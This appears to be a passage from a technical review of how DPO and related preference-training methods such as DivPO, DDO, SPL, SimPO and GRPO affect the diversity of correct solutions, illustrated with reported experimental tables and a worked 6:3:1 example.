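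Their first task resembles a problem with a checker and many correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed JSON format that a program could verify. Each DPO pair had a valid winner and an invalid loser. Most DivPO pairs contained two valid answers, with an unusual one preferred to an ordinary one, but some paired a valid answer with an invalid one to maintain quality. They generated 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs. The last column in the table gives the approximate number of distinct values, calculated by multiplying this ratio by the number of valid outputs.

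| | Valid outputs | Diversity, average of the three attributes | Distinct values per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO, offline | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| DPO, online | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO, offline (rare words) | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,400 |
| DivPO, online (rare words) | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

Lanchantin and colleagues take the DPO rows as evidence that DPO is prone to collapse. They are right about online DPO, which produced fewer distinct values than the original model from more than twice as many valid outputs. The offline figure doesn't support the claim. Doubling the number of valid outputs lowers the share that are new even if the underlying distribution stays the same, because popular names come up again. Offline DPO produced nearly twice as many distinct values as the original model, which is compatible with the first answer.

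A compounding frequency effect would explain the difference between the two DPO runs. In the online version, answers that become slightly more common also appear as winners more often in the next batch, which makes them even more common.

DivPO had a large effect on both versions, and nearly all of its outputs were still valid. It also helped on a harder task, listing five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With a moderate threshold, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but a reward model scored them 6.4% lower. The original model then wrote full stories from the lists. These stories averaged 766 distinct words per title with its own lists, 708 with DPO's and 814 with DivPO's at the same threshold. A looser threshold raised DivPO's average to 921 but produced the lowest quality score of any setting.

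### Setting the proportions directly

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the exponent γ into the labels. Its method, DDO, gives each pair of successful answers a target ratio, which is the reference model's ratio raised to a power α between 0 and 1. The target is the reference model's ratio at α = 1 and equal frequency at α = 0. The paper normally uses α = 0.5, which partly evens out the proportions.

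The label for such a pair is the probability that one trace wins, rather than a fixed winner. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, A should win 45.7% of its comparisons with B and 39.0% of those with C. At α = 1 every such label is 50%, the same as a tie. Pairs of a success and a failure keep the ordinary label, so the gap between right and wrong can still grow without limit. The other pairs keep the successes in the chosen proportions.

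Ko and colleagues apply this to agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment. They take a successful run, return to a point partway through, and have a much larger model propose different actions and play each one to the end. Some of these continuations succeed and others fail. They then train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on three benchmarks: BabyAI (navigating and handling objects), BabaIsAI (puzzles in which the player can change the rules) and WebShop (buying a product online). To measure diversity, they group successful runs that differ only superficially, count each group as one strategy, and divide the number of strategies by the total number of runs. The table shows averages across the benchmarks.

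| | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per run |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (SFT) model | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DivPO, adapted, two versions | 0.67 and 0.69 | 0.32 and 0.33 |
| DPO with ties, Rao–Kupper and Davidson | 0.65 and 0.60 | 0.31 and 0.31 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The DPO row is fairly good evidence for the third answer at the level of strategies. If training removed errors but kept the proportions among successes, a fixed number of runs should produce more distinct successful strategies. Under DPO, they produced fewer on all three benchmarks, although the success rate rose on two and stayed the same on the third. The runs used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and so probably exaggerates any concentration. Raising the temperature to 1.5 brought DPO's strategy count to 0.39, almost level with DDO's, but its success rate was still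 only 0.67.

DDO's extra strategies were also useful when a run was disrupted. Ko and colleagues took successful BabyAI runs, swapped one action for another, and let the same model continue. The DDO model still finished the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO model.

Neither of the simpler remedies did well here. The adapted versions of DivPO hardly differed from DPO. DivPO had a large effect in its original task of inventing people, possibly because that task offered a large pool of samples, whereas the adapted versions choose among a few continuations from one situation. The tie-aware losses lowered the average success rate without adding strategies, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found in translation.

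Ko and colleagues also varied α on BabyAI alone, where the reference model succeeded 82% of the time and found 0.49 distinct strategies per run.

| α | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference's proportions) | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 0 (equal frequencies) | 0.87 | 0.48 |

With α = 1, the labels' targets matched the reference's proportions among successful actions, but the trained model still found fewer strategies than the reference model. The labels cover only the continuations in the data, so successful routes that the larger model didn't propose have no target. Shared weights could also have moved probability towards common strategies in ways that the pairwise targets didn't correct. Equal frequencies did worse than the intermediate setting on both measures, so making the labels more even didn't reliably make the model's behaviour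 more even.

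## How the reference model and the KL penalty are set

At the optimum, with rewards of 1 and 0, lowering β moves probability from wrong traces to correct ones and leaves A, B and C at 6:3:1. In a real run, β also influences how far the policy moves from the reference model, and so how much other effects can distort these proportions.

### What β does during a run

The DPO loss depends on βΔ, where Δ is how much training has raised the preferred trace's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. An implied probability of 90% that a correct trace beats a wrong one requires βΔ to reach log 9, or about 2.2. That takes a Δ of 4.4 at β = 0.5, 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01.

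Any side effect that grows with Δ is therefore larger when β is small. If, for illustration, shared weights raise log(A/B) by 5% of Δ, an initial A-to-B ratio of 2:1 becomes 2.5:1 at β = 0.5, 6:1 at β = 0.1, and about 118,000:1 at β = 0.01.

A smaller β also slows training down, which works the other way. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β multiplies the gradient as well as setting the optimum. The gradient with respect to Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), which is β/2 at the start. If training effectively stops once this falls below some tolerance τ, the policy ends at

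$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

This formula holds for β above 2τ. Below that, the gradient is too weak for training to start. The movement peaks at a β of about 4.6τ and declines at higher values.

Kruzhilov saw this pattern when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at very small β the policy hardly moved. The fitted τ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak in KL divergence near β = 0.003. The usual range of β, 0.01 to 0.1, lies above this peak, so within that range a smaller β lets the policy move further, as in the standard account. The peak's position depends on the learning rate and the length of the run, and Adam-type optimisers hide much of the effect unless β is very small.

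This double role may explain why papers disagree about the direction of β's effect. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes larger values as enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones as anchoring the policy more tightly to the reference. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preferences. This is true of the first gradient steps, but at the optimum a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *The Viscosity of Logic* also reports that two training paths ending at the same β produced measurably different scores on fixed tests, which would not have happened if both had reached a single optimum set by β.

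A developer cannot compare two values of β by their loss. A run with β = 0.01 and Δ = 40 has the same loss as one with β = 0.02 and Δ = 20, although the model in the first run has moved twice as far. Kruzhilov found two such runs on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, with almost identical validation losses. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by β leaves the optimum unchanged and gives such runs different losses.

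None of this measures variety, and other comparisons of β come only a little closer to measuring it. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and found that larger values limited the damage to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Slocum and colleagues found that models solved mathematical problems much better with β = 0.1 than with 0.01.

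The translation experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues in the previous section is more relevant because it tracked pairs of equally good answers. Under plain DPO, the probability ratios between the answers in each pair stayed much closer to the reference model's ratios at β = 1 than at β = 0.1, but still differed from them considerably.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the divergence DPO uses, and extend the method to other divergences. Let $u$ be a trace's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. An f-divergence is the average of $f(u)$ over traces from the reference, for some convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. DPO's penalty, often called reverse KL, has $f(u) = u\log u$. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and has $f(u) = -\log u$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the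 average of the two, as a compromise between reverse and forward KL.

The new objective is the average reward minus β times the f-divergence. At its maximum, moving a little probability from one trace to another can't help, so $r - \beta f'(u)$ must equal the same number λ for every trace. Solving for $u$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = (f')^{-1}\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

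The right-hand side depends on the trace only through its reward. A, B and C have equal rewards, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and γ = 1 again. Here are the optima for the running example at β = 0.5.

| Penalty | All correct traces | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 0.881 | 0.528 | 0.264 | 0.088 | 1.71 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.951 | 0.571 | 0.285 | 0.095 | 1.27 |
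| Forward KL | 0.809 | 0.485 | 0.243 | 0.081 | 2.09 |

The proportions are 6:3:1 in every row, but entropy differs a good deal, because each penalty leaves a different amount of probability on the hundred wrong traces. (The same β doesn't mean the same strictness under different divergences, so the order of the rows has no deeper meaning.)

The result requires $f'$ to be invertible, which excludes total variation, a case Wang and colleagues leave for future work. Total variation penalises every unit of probability moved equally, so a policy that moves all the wrong traces' probability to A scores the same as one that keeps the correct traces' 6:3:1 ratio.

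Experiments with these penalties nevertheless find differences in variety. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a chat preference dataset and sampled 25 responses per prompt. The distinct word pair score is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
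| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Between the two KLs (α = 0.5) | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

If accuracy here means what it usually does for DPO, how often the model ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one, then the model trained with forward KL did little better than guessing. Its outputs may be more varied partly because it learned less.

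Chat responses also have unequal rewards, and the two penalties change their relative frequencies by different amounts. If A's reward is 1, B's and C's are 0.5, and β = 0.1, reverse KL multiplies the ratio of A to B by 148 and forward KL multiplies it by about 16. But if B's and C's rewards are 0.9, forward KL changes the ratio more, multiplying it by 3.7, compared with 2.7 for reverse KL.

The penalties also lead to different training paths. In ordinary DPO with a separate score for each trace, a step changes only the two scores in the pair. With forward KL, the gradient on each log-probability is divided by $u$, so it is larger for a rejected trace that has fallen than for a preferred one that has risen. The two gradients no longer cancel in the softmax, so every other trace's score rises in proportion to its current probability, which favours A over C. But dividing by $u$ also gives a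 larger gradient to any preferred trace that has gained less than the others, which helps restore the reference's proportions. Which effect is larger probably depends on the data, and Wang and colleagues' measurements can't separate them.

### Weighting variety separately

To change the proportions among equally rewarded traces, the penalty has to stop treating the policy's entropy and its closeness to the reference as a single quantity. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two the separate weights α and β described earlier. It maximises

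$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \alpha\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y) \;+\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

With α = β, the last two terms add up to the usual KL penalty. At the maximum, $r - \alpha\log\pi + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for every trace, and so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The last factor is the same for all equally rewarded traces, so γ = β/α. The table shows the optimum for the running example with β = 0.1.

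| α | γ | All correct traces | A : B : C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 1.000 | 6 : 3 : 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.000 | 4.5 : 2.5 : 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.960 | 2.4 : 1.7 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 1.2 : 1.1 : 1 |

Raising α also evens out the frequencies of the wrong traces. At α = 1, the hundred rare mistakes gain so much probability that the policy is right only a tenth of the time, far less often than the reference. If the labels favoured the correct trace 99% of the time, instead of the 73% implied by rewards of 1 and 0, the policy would be right about 80% of the time.

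Slocum and colleagues' argument for SPL is mostly about disagreement between people. If a share $p$ of raters prefer one answer to another, the optimal policy under ordinary DPO gives that answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and 80% of raters prefer the first, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes the first 99.9999% of the time. SPL replaces the exponent with 1/α, so at α = 1 the policy writes the first answer 80% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it.

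This is a good argument about contested opinions, but it does not show that DPO concentrates correct traces. When raters are indifferent between two solutions, $p$ is one half for both, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model.

Their geometry example, with its 60:40 split between synthetic and coordinate solutions, confuses how often raters prefer each kind with how often the reference model writes it. If 60% of raters preferred the synthetic proof in a direct comparison, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 would indeed multiply its odds by 58. But if the reference model writes the two kinds 60:40 and gets both right equally often, nobody has expressed a preference between them, and the optimum stays at 60:40.

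The same distinction partly settles the earlier disagreement between Rafailov and colleagues, who credit the KL penalty with preserving variety, and Slocum and colleagues, who blame it for the loss of variety. The penalty does protect variety, because without it training would optimise only the reward. At the usual strengths, though, it protects very little when rewards differ, and the part of it that ties the model to the reference keeps rare correct traces at the low proportions they have there.

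Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general chat preferences with β = 0.1, then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 200 from MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer. The second column shows results at a slightly higher sampling temperature, which flattens each next-token distribution.

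| | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α = 1.1β | SPL, α = 1.2β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K hard, 1 sample | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K hard, 128 samples | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH hard, 128 samples | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K medium, 128 samples | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH medium, 128 samples | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

SPL did best on hard problems, and ordinary DPO did best on medium ones. The best α differed between the two hard sets, and SPL with α = 1.2β did worse than DPO on hard GSM8K problems. Each hard set is only part of the 200 problems, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. When both methods used min-p sampling, which discards very unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

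These results are weak evidence about γ among correct traces. Slocum and colleagues show that, for any one problem, the temperature that is best for a single attempt is also best for 128. The gain at 128 attempts comes from averaging over problems, because a small rise in the success rate on a hard problem raises the average more than an equal fall on an easy problem lowers it. SPL produced 17% more unique solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. If "solutions" means final answers, at most one per problem can be right, so the additional ones are wrong.

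In *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to agents that fix bugs over many steps. They prove that, for two equally rewarded solutions, DPO keeps the reference's ratio, while their method, EntroPO, raises the relative frequency of the rarer one. Their weights correspond to γ = 0.91, which would turn 6:3:1 into about 5.1:2.7:1. In the introduction they blame DPO for "diversity collapse", but their proof shows only that DPO does not reverse a collapse that has already happened.

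With Qwen3-Coder-30B, EntroPO in its DPO form resolved 49.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 43.8% after SFT alone. Choosing the best of 16 attempts raised EntroPO's score to 57.7%. Yu and colleagues report that EntroPO beat an equivalent DPO method without the entropy term, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts.

Even an exponent of 0.91 can have a large effect, because it acts on the probability of a whole trace. In the earlier example, a 200-token solution has a log-probability of −60 and a 400-token one has −120. Compared with the reference, the optimum raises the odds of the longer solution over the shorter one by a factor of about 230 at γ = 0.91 and about 22,000 at γ = 0.83, although the shorter one stays far more likely. Exponents well below 1 therefore shift probability towards long solutions, which may be one reason why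 quality drops when α is large.

The same adjustment can also make a model more concentrated. In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) multiply the entropy term by a factor below 1 to reduce entropy. A factor of 0.8 gives γ = 1.25 and a ratio of about 9.4:3.9:1.

### Fixed, reset or absent

Developers who run DPO in several rounds can reset the reference to the current policy before each new round instead of keeping it fixed. The optimum then keeps the proportions of the new reference, including any distortion from earlier rounds.

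Suppose that in round one the raters prefer A's style and choose it over B or C 52.5% of the time. This corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1, which multiplies A's odds by $e$ (about 2.7) when β = 0.1. In round two, the raters either judge the three correct traces equal or keep the same preference. The table shows the optimum after each round.

| | After round 1 | After round 2, preference gone | After round 2, preference remains |
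|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 16 : 3 : 1 | 6 : 3 : 1 | 16 : 3 : 1 |
| Reset reference | 16 : 3 : 1 | 16 : 3 : 1 | 44 : 3 : 1 |

Unbiased labels in round two can undo the mistake of round one if the reference is fixed, but if the reference is reset, the same labels preserve the 16:3:1 ratio because it is the new baseline. If the preference continues after a reset, each round multiplies A's odds by 2.7 again. In general, $n$ rounds with resets and unchanging rewards have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by $n$.

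Resetting the reference model after each round is attractive because gains in accuracy compound. At β = 0.5, the policy is right 88.1% of the time after one round and 98.2% after two, and A, B and C stay at 6:3:1 if their rewards are equal. But the exponent γ compounds too. If each round applies γ = 1.2 relative to its own reference, the overall exponent after five rounds is 2.5. With SPL at γ = 0.83, it is 0.40.

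A fixed reference has an advantage only if training gets close to the optimum. A short second round at a small β would leave most of the distortion in place, as the earlier calculation of the restoring force showed. Even if the labels never marked a correct trace as rejected, the ratio might not return to 6:3:1.

A third option is to have no reference at all. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, scores each trace by its own average log-probability per token. Its loss is

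$$-\log\sigma(\beta m - \delta)$$

where $m$ is the preferred trace's average minus the rejected one's, and δ is a margin that the developer sets. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, say that SimPO drops the reference for efficiency and averages over tokens to control length.

For traces of equal length, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theory describes SimPO if one constant level replaces each trace's reference probability. Suppose all the traces in the running example are equally long, β divided by that length is 0.5, and δ is zero. The initial weight on a pair is then 0.11 if A is the preferred trace, 0.15 if B is and 0.24 if C is, whereas in ordinary DPO all three would be 0.50. SimPO therefore pushes the rarest correct trace up hardest, and with smoothed labels its optimum is a 1:1:1 ratio. The second answer is right about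 SimPO, although it is wrong about ordinary DPO in general.

Averaging over tokens also avoids the preference for length that would come from making whole solutions equally likely. A 200-token solution and a 400-token one get the same score if both have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, but the longer one is still far less likely as a whole.

Without a reference, however, nothing in the loss favours the SFT model's distribution over any other, so the loss doesn't correct changes that shared weights cause in the probabilities of traces outside the pairs. CPO, another method without a reference, adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. This pulls the policy towards the proportions among those answers. They are 6:3:1 if the answers were sampled from the SFT model, but if a different model produced the answers, the proportions reflect that model's distribution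 instead.

### Drawing pairs from the current policy

In online DPO, the next training pairs come from answers the policy generates during training. Shi and colleagues analyse how the choice of pairs affects convergence when each answer has its own score and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1. They define the error as the gap between the true difference in two answers' rewards and the difference the policy implies.

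If every pair of answers is equally likely to appear, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. The proposed sampler mixes such pairs with others in which the policy has raised the probability of one answer relative to the reference and lowered that of the other. This lowers the bound to $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five steps, the two bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002.

Both samplers lead to the same optimum, so γ is 1 for equally rewarded traces with either sampler. At that optimum, the policy predicts every pair's win rate correctly, so each pair's average gradient is zero and sampling some pairs more often doesn't change the optimum.

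The proposed sampler picks answers by implicit reward rather than by their probability under the policy, so it draws A, B and C equally often when their implicit rewards are equal, however rare C is.

These bounds assume exact gradients. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the typical error in a reward difference is at most 14 times the noise scale, or 0.014 for a noise scale of 0.001. Dividing this error by β gives the error in the log of a probability ratio, so the ratio of A to B could be off by about 15% at β = 0.1 and by a factor of four at β = 0.01.

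When a checker labels the pairs, the correct trace is always preferred, the update from a pair never reaches zero, and the choice of sampler starts to affect the result. Pairs drawn from the policy then produce the compounding frequency effect described in the previous section. This effect slows as the policy improves, because a pair is only useful if one answer is right and the other wrong. Two random samples form such a pair 21% of the time when the policy is right 88.1% of the time, but only 2% of the time when it is right 99% of the time.

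## What training runs on mathematics and code show

Most DPO experiments on mathematics and code report accuracy and little else. In *Progress or Regress?*, still among the most useful exceptions, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran DPO for several rounds and measured variety among correct solutions separately, so the removal of wrong solutions can't by itself explain their results.

### Repeated DPO

Wu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice general knowledge) and MBPP (short Python programs). The first round was SFT on each dataset's solutions. In every later round, the current model wrote 50 answers per problem, and one epoch of DPO with β = 0.3 trained it to prefer right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.8% after the first round to 71.0% after its best DPO round. On MBPP, it rose from 35.2% to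 37.0%.

They then computed three diversity scores for Mistral-7B's samples: the share of word sequences in a set of solutions that are distinct, the average dissimilarity between pairs of solutions when each is represented as a vector of its meaning, and the share of equations that are distinct. All three fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect solutions.

The two shares are weaker evidence than the pairwise score because, like the share of distinct names in the DivPO experiment, they fall as the number of correct answers grows, even if the proportions stay the same. The pairwise score doesn't depend on the number of correct answers. In the running example, two randomly chosen correct answers have different traces 54% of the time at 6:3:1, whether the model is right half the time or always. The figure is 35% at γ = 2 and 67% at γ = 0.

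The fall in the pairwise score fits the third answer, and so does the drop in distinct successful strategies that Ko and colleagues found in agents. The fall in the score is not conclusive, because as the model improves, the average includes problems that it used to get wrong, and these may have fewer correct methods to begin with. Wu and colleagues plot the scores without giving their values, so the results don't yield an estimate of γ. The frequency effect can also compound here, as it can in online DPO.

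The same experiments roughly test the second answer. Wu and colleagues also ran repeated SFT, which, much like STaR, trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that STaR concentrates correct traces while DPO evens them out. In the experiments, both repeated SFT and DPO reduced variety, though DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning. The theory therefore ranks the two methods correctly on variety in meaning but is wrong about the direction of DPO's effect.

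Wu and colleagues use as a case study a GSM8K problem with two easily recognised correct methods. A 300-gram bag of crisps holds five servings of 250 calories each, and the task is to find how many grams someone with 200 calories left for the day can eat. One method is to work out that 200 calories is 0.16 of the bag and multiply by 300 grams. The other is to work out that it is 0.8 of a serving and multiply by 60 grams. Both give 48 grams, and both appear in the model's samples. Counting how often each method appears among the correct answers in each round would directly measure the change in proportions. The share of distinct equations comes closest to this, but it may count 5 × 250 and 250 × 5 as different equations.

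### Entropy in online DPO and GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the loss comes from training on freshly written answers by varying how often the model writes new ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics. Each DPO pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, with β = 0.1. In the offline run, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the other runs, they replaced it with a more recent copy of the policy every 100 steps, every 10 steps or every step, and reset the reference model too. They compared these runs with GRPO, which used a fixed reference model and a much weaker KL penalty of 0.001.

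| | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, NuminaMath | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | no large fall recorded |
| DPO, new answers every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | fell substantially |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | fell substantially |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | fell substantially |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | fell substantially |

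The offline result may be misleading. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the training answers, which in the offline run came from the starting model. They acknowledge that offline DPO may also have reduced entropy without the measurement detecting it.

Online DPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy, and entropy fell substantially under both. If DPO evened out the frequencies of correct traces and GRPO did not change them, DPO should have kept more entropy, other things being equal. The comparison is imperfect because the entropy figures include both correct and incorrect answers and the two methods used different penalties, but it does not support the view that DPO evens out correct traces.

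The removal of wrong answers explains less of the fall than the running example might suggest. The entropy of the whole distribution is

$$H = h(p) + p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy, $H_{\text{right}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the entropies within the two groups, and $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about which group an answer belongs to. That uncertainty is at most 0.69, which is tiny for a solution of several hundred tokens. Suppose wrong solutions have twice the entropy of right ones and both groups keep their internal proportions. Raising accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6% then lowers $H$ by only about 3%. Even a rise to 60% would lower it by only 16%.

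Average solution length stayed stable in these runs, so a substantial fall in next-token entropy means that the right solutions, the wrong solutions or both became more concentrated. Both probably did, because right and wrong solutions to the same problem share much of their text, although it is possible that only the wrong ones did. Concentration in both groups would fit the third answer.

Even a modest exponent can more than halve entropy. If every token were an independent choice between two words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the probabilities of whole traces to the power 1.5 and renormalising would cut entropy per token from 0.33 to 0.15 nats.

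Likelihood displacement probably did not cause this concentration. Lanchantin and colleagues report that preferred answers did not lose much probability during training. They also found no benefit from adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, as *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) had done in an earlier form of repeated DPO.

The frequency effect is a more likely cause, because the winners are chosen at random, so more of them use a common correct method than a rare one. Adam would normally weaken this effect, but the settings of these runs largely prevented that.

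Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant. Lanchantin and colleagues raised this constant to 0.0001 because training kept diverging, and they capped the length of the whole gradient at 1. With 8 billion weights, a typical weight's gradient is then at most about 0.00001, a tenth of the constant. The updates were therefore close to plain gradient descent, which the frequency calculation assumes.

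Lanchantin and colleagues found that online training on mathematics was less stable when they kept the reference model fixed instead of resetting it. Answers were more likely to become extremely short, and performance was more likely to fall. Short answers were more often correct at the start, so they made up more of the winners. Short solutions also tend to have higher probabilities than long ones, so a shift towards them looks like γ above 1.

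Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding an entropy bonus to DPO, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout training.

### Solving the same problems more reliably

Other studies count how many problems a model can solve in several attempts. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran one round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using preference pairs labelled by whether the final answer was correct. On MATH-500, accuracy with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) rose from 64.2% to 74.2%. Pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, fell from 87.8% to 87.6%, a difference of one problem.

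If DPO had improved the odds of a correct answer equally on every problem, pass@8 would have risen too. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, doubling the odds raises pass@8 from 0.34 to 0.55. The gains must have come mostly from problems the original model could already solve within eight attempts.

*Sequent-Prover* (October 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing SFT and DPO on shared datasets. It trains models to reason with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The SFT and DPO versions of a 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8.

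DPO's gains were more consistent on measures of reliability, including pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed. Pass^4 can rise substantially when pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, barely changes. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 80% to 90%, pass^4 rises from 0.41 to 0.66, but pass@4 rises only from 0.998 to 0.9999.

Neither study measures the relative frequencies of different correct solutions, because pass^4 and pass@k do not depend on how the total probability of correct traces is divided among them. The results are compatible with all three answers.

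### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

A trained model can solve fewer problems than the model it started from when both get more attempts at each problem. Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one, and training raises the success rate per attempt from 50% to 90% on the easy problem but lowers it from 5% to 0.1% on the hard one.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 | Average pass@64 |
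|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| After | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The trained model does much better than the original with one attempt but much worse with 64. Within 64 attempts, the original model nearly always solves the hard problem, while the trained model usually doesn't.

None of these figures depends on γ. Suppose the hard problem has three correct traces with probabilities of 0.030, 0.015 and 0.005 before training. They could fall to 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, which keeps the ratio at 6:3:1 and gives γ = 1. They could also fall to about 0.00033 each, which gives γ = 0. The total is 0.001 in both cases, so the row in the table is the same. γ can also rise to 2 on every problem without lowering pass@k on any of them, provided that accuracy rises.

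The fall on the hard problem shows that training has not reached the optimum of the first answer there, because that optimum never makes correct answers less likely. The fall may have happened because the model came to favour a single method and now uses it on problems where that method fails. In that case, γ would probably be above 1 on other problems, where several methods work. But the model may instead have become more likely to make a common mistake.

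Training runs with GRPO show this crossover. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports pass@k for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three mathematics competitions and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| | pass@1, before | pass@1, after GRPO | Largest k, before | Largest k, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AMC 2023 | 23.4 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
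| Llama, AIME 2025 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.7 | 53.3 | 88.0 | 72.6 |

The competition tests are small. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 50% to 40% amounts to three problems. The MATH-500 result is more convincing, since the trained model fails on 77 more problems than the original.

The crossover doesn't happen on every task. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B after GRPO training on mathematics. On HumanEval, which consists of programming problems, pass@k grew with k about as fast as it did for the original model. On GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, pass@1 improved but pass@k grew more slowly. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that varies its guesses will eventually pick the right option. The slower growth may therefore partly reflect less guessing rather than fewer ways of solving the problem.

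Tu and colleagues' flat pass@8 does not establish that DPO avoids the crossover. On MATH-500, the model trained with GRPO had lost its lead by the fourth of the nine values of k, with 63.5% against 64.1%. A flat result at eight attempts could be the point where the two curves meet. A fair comparison would require training the same model with both methods and testing each with up to hundreds of attempts.

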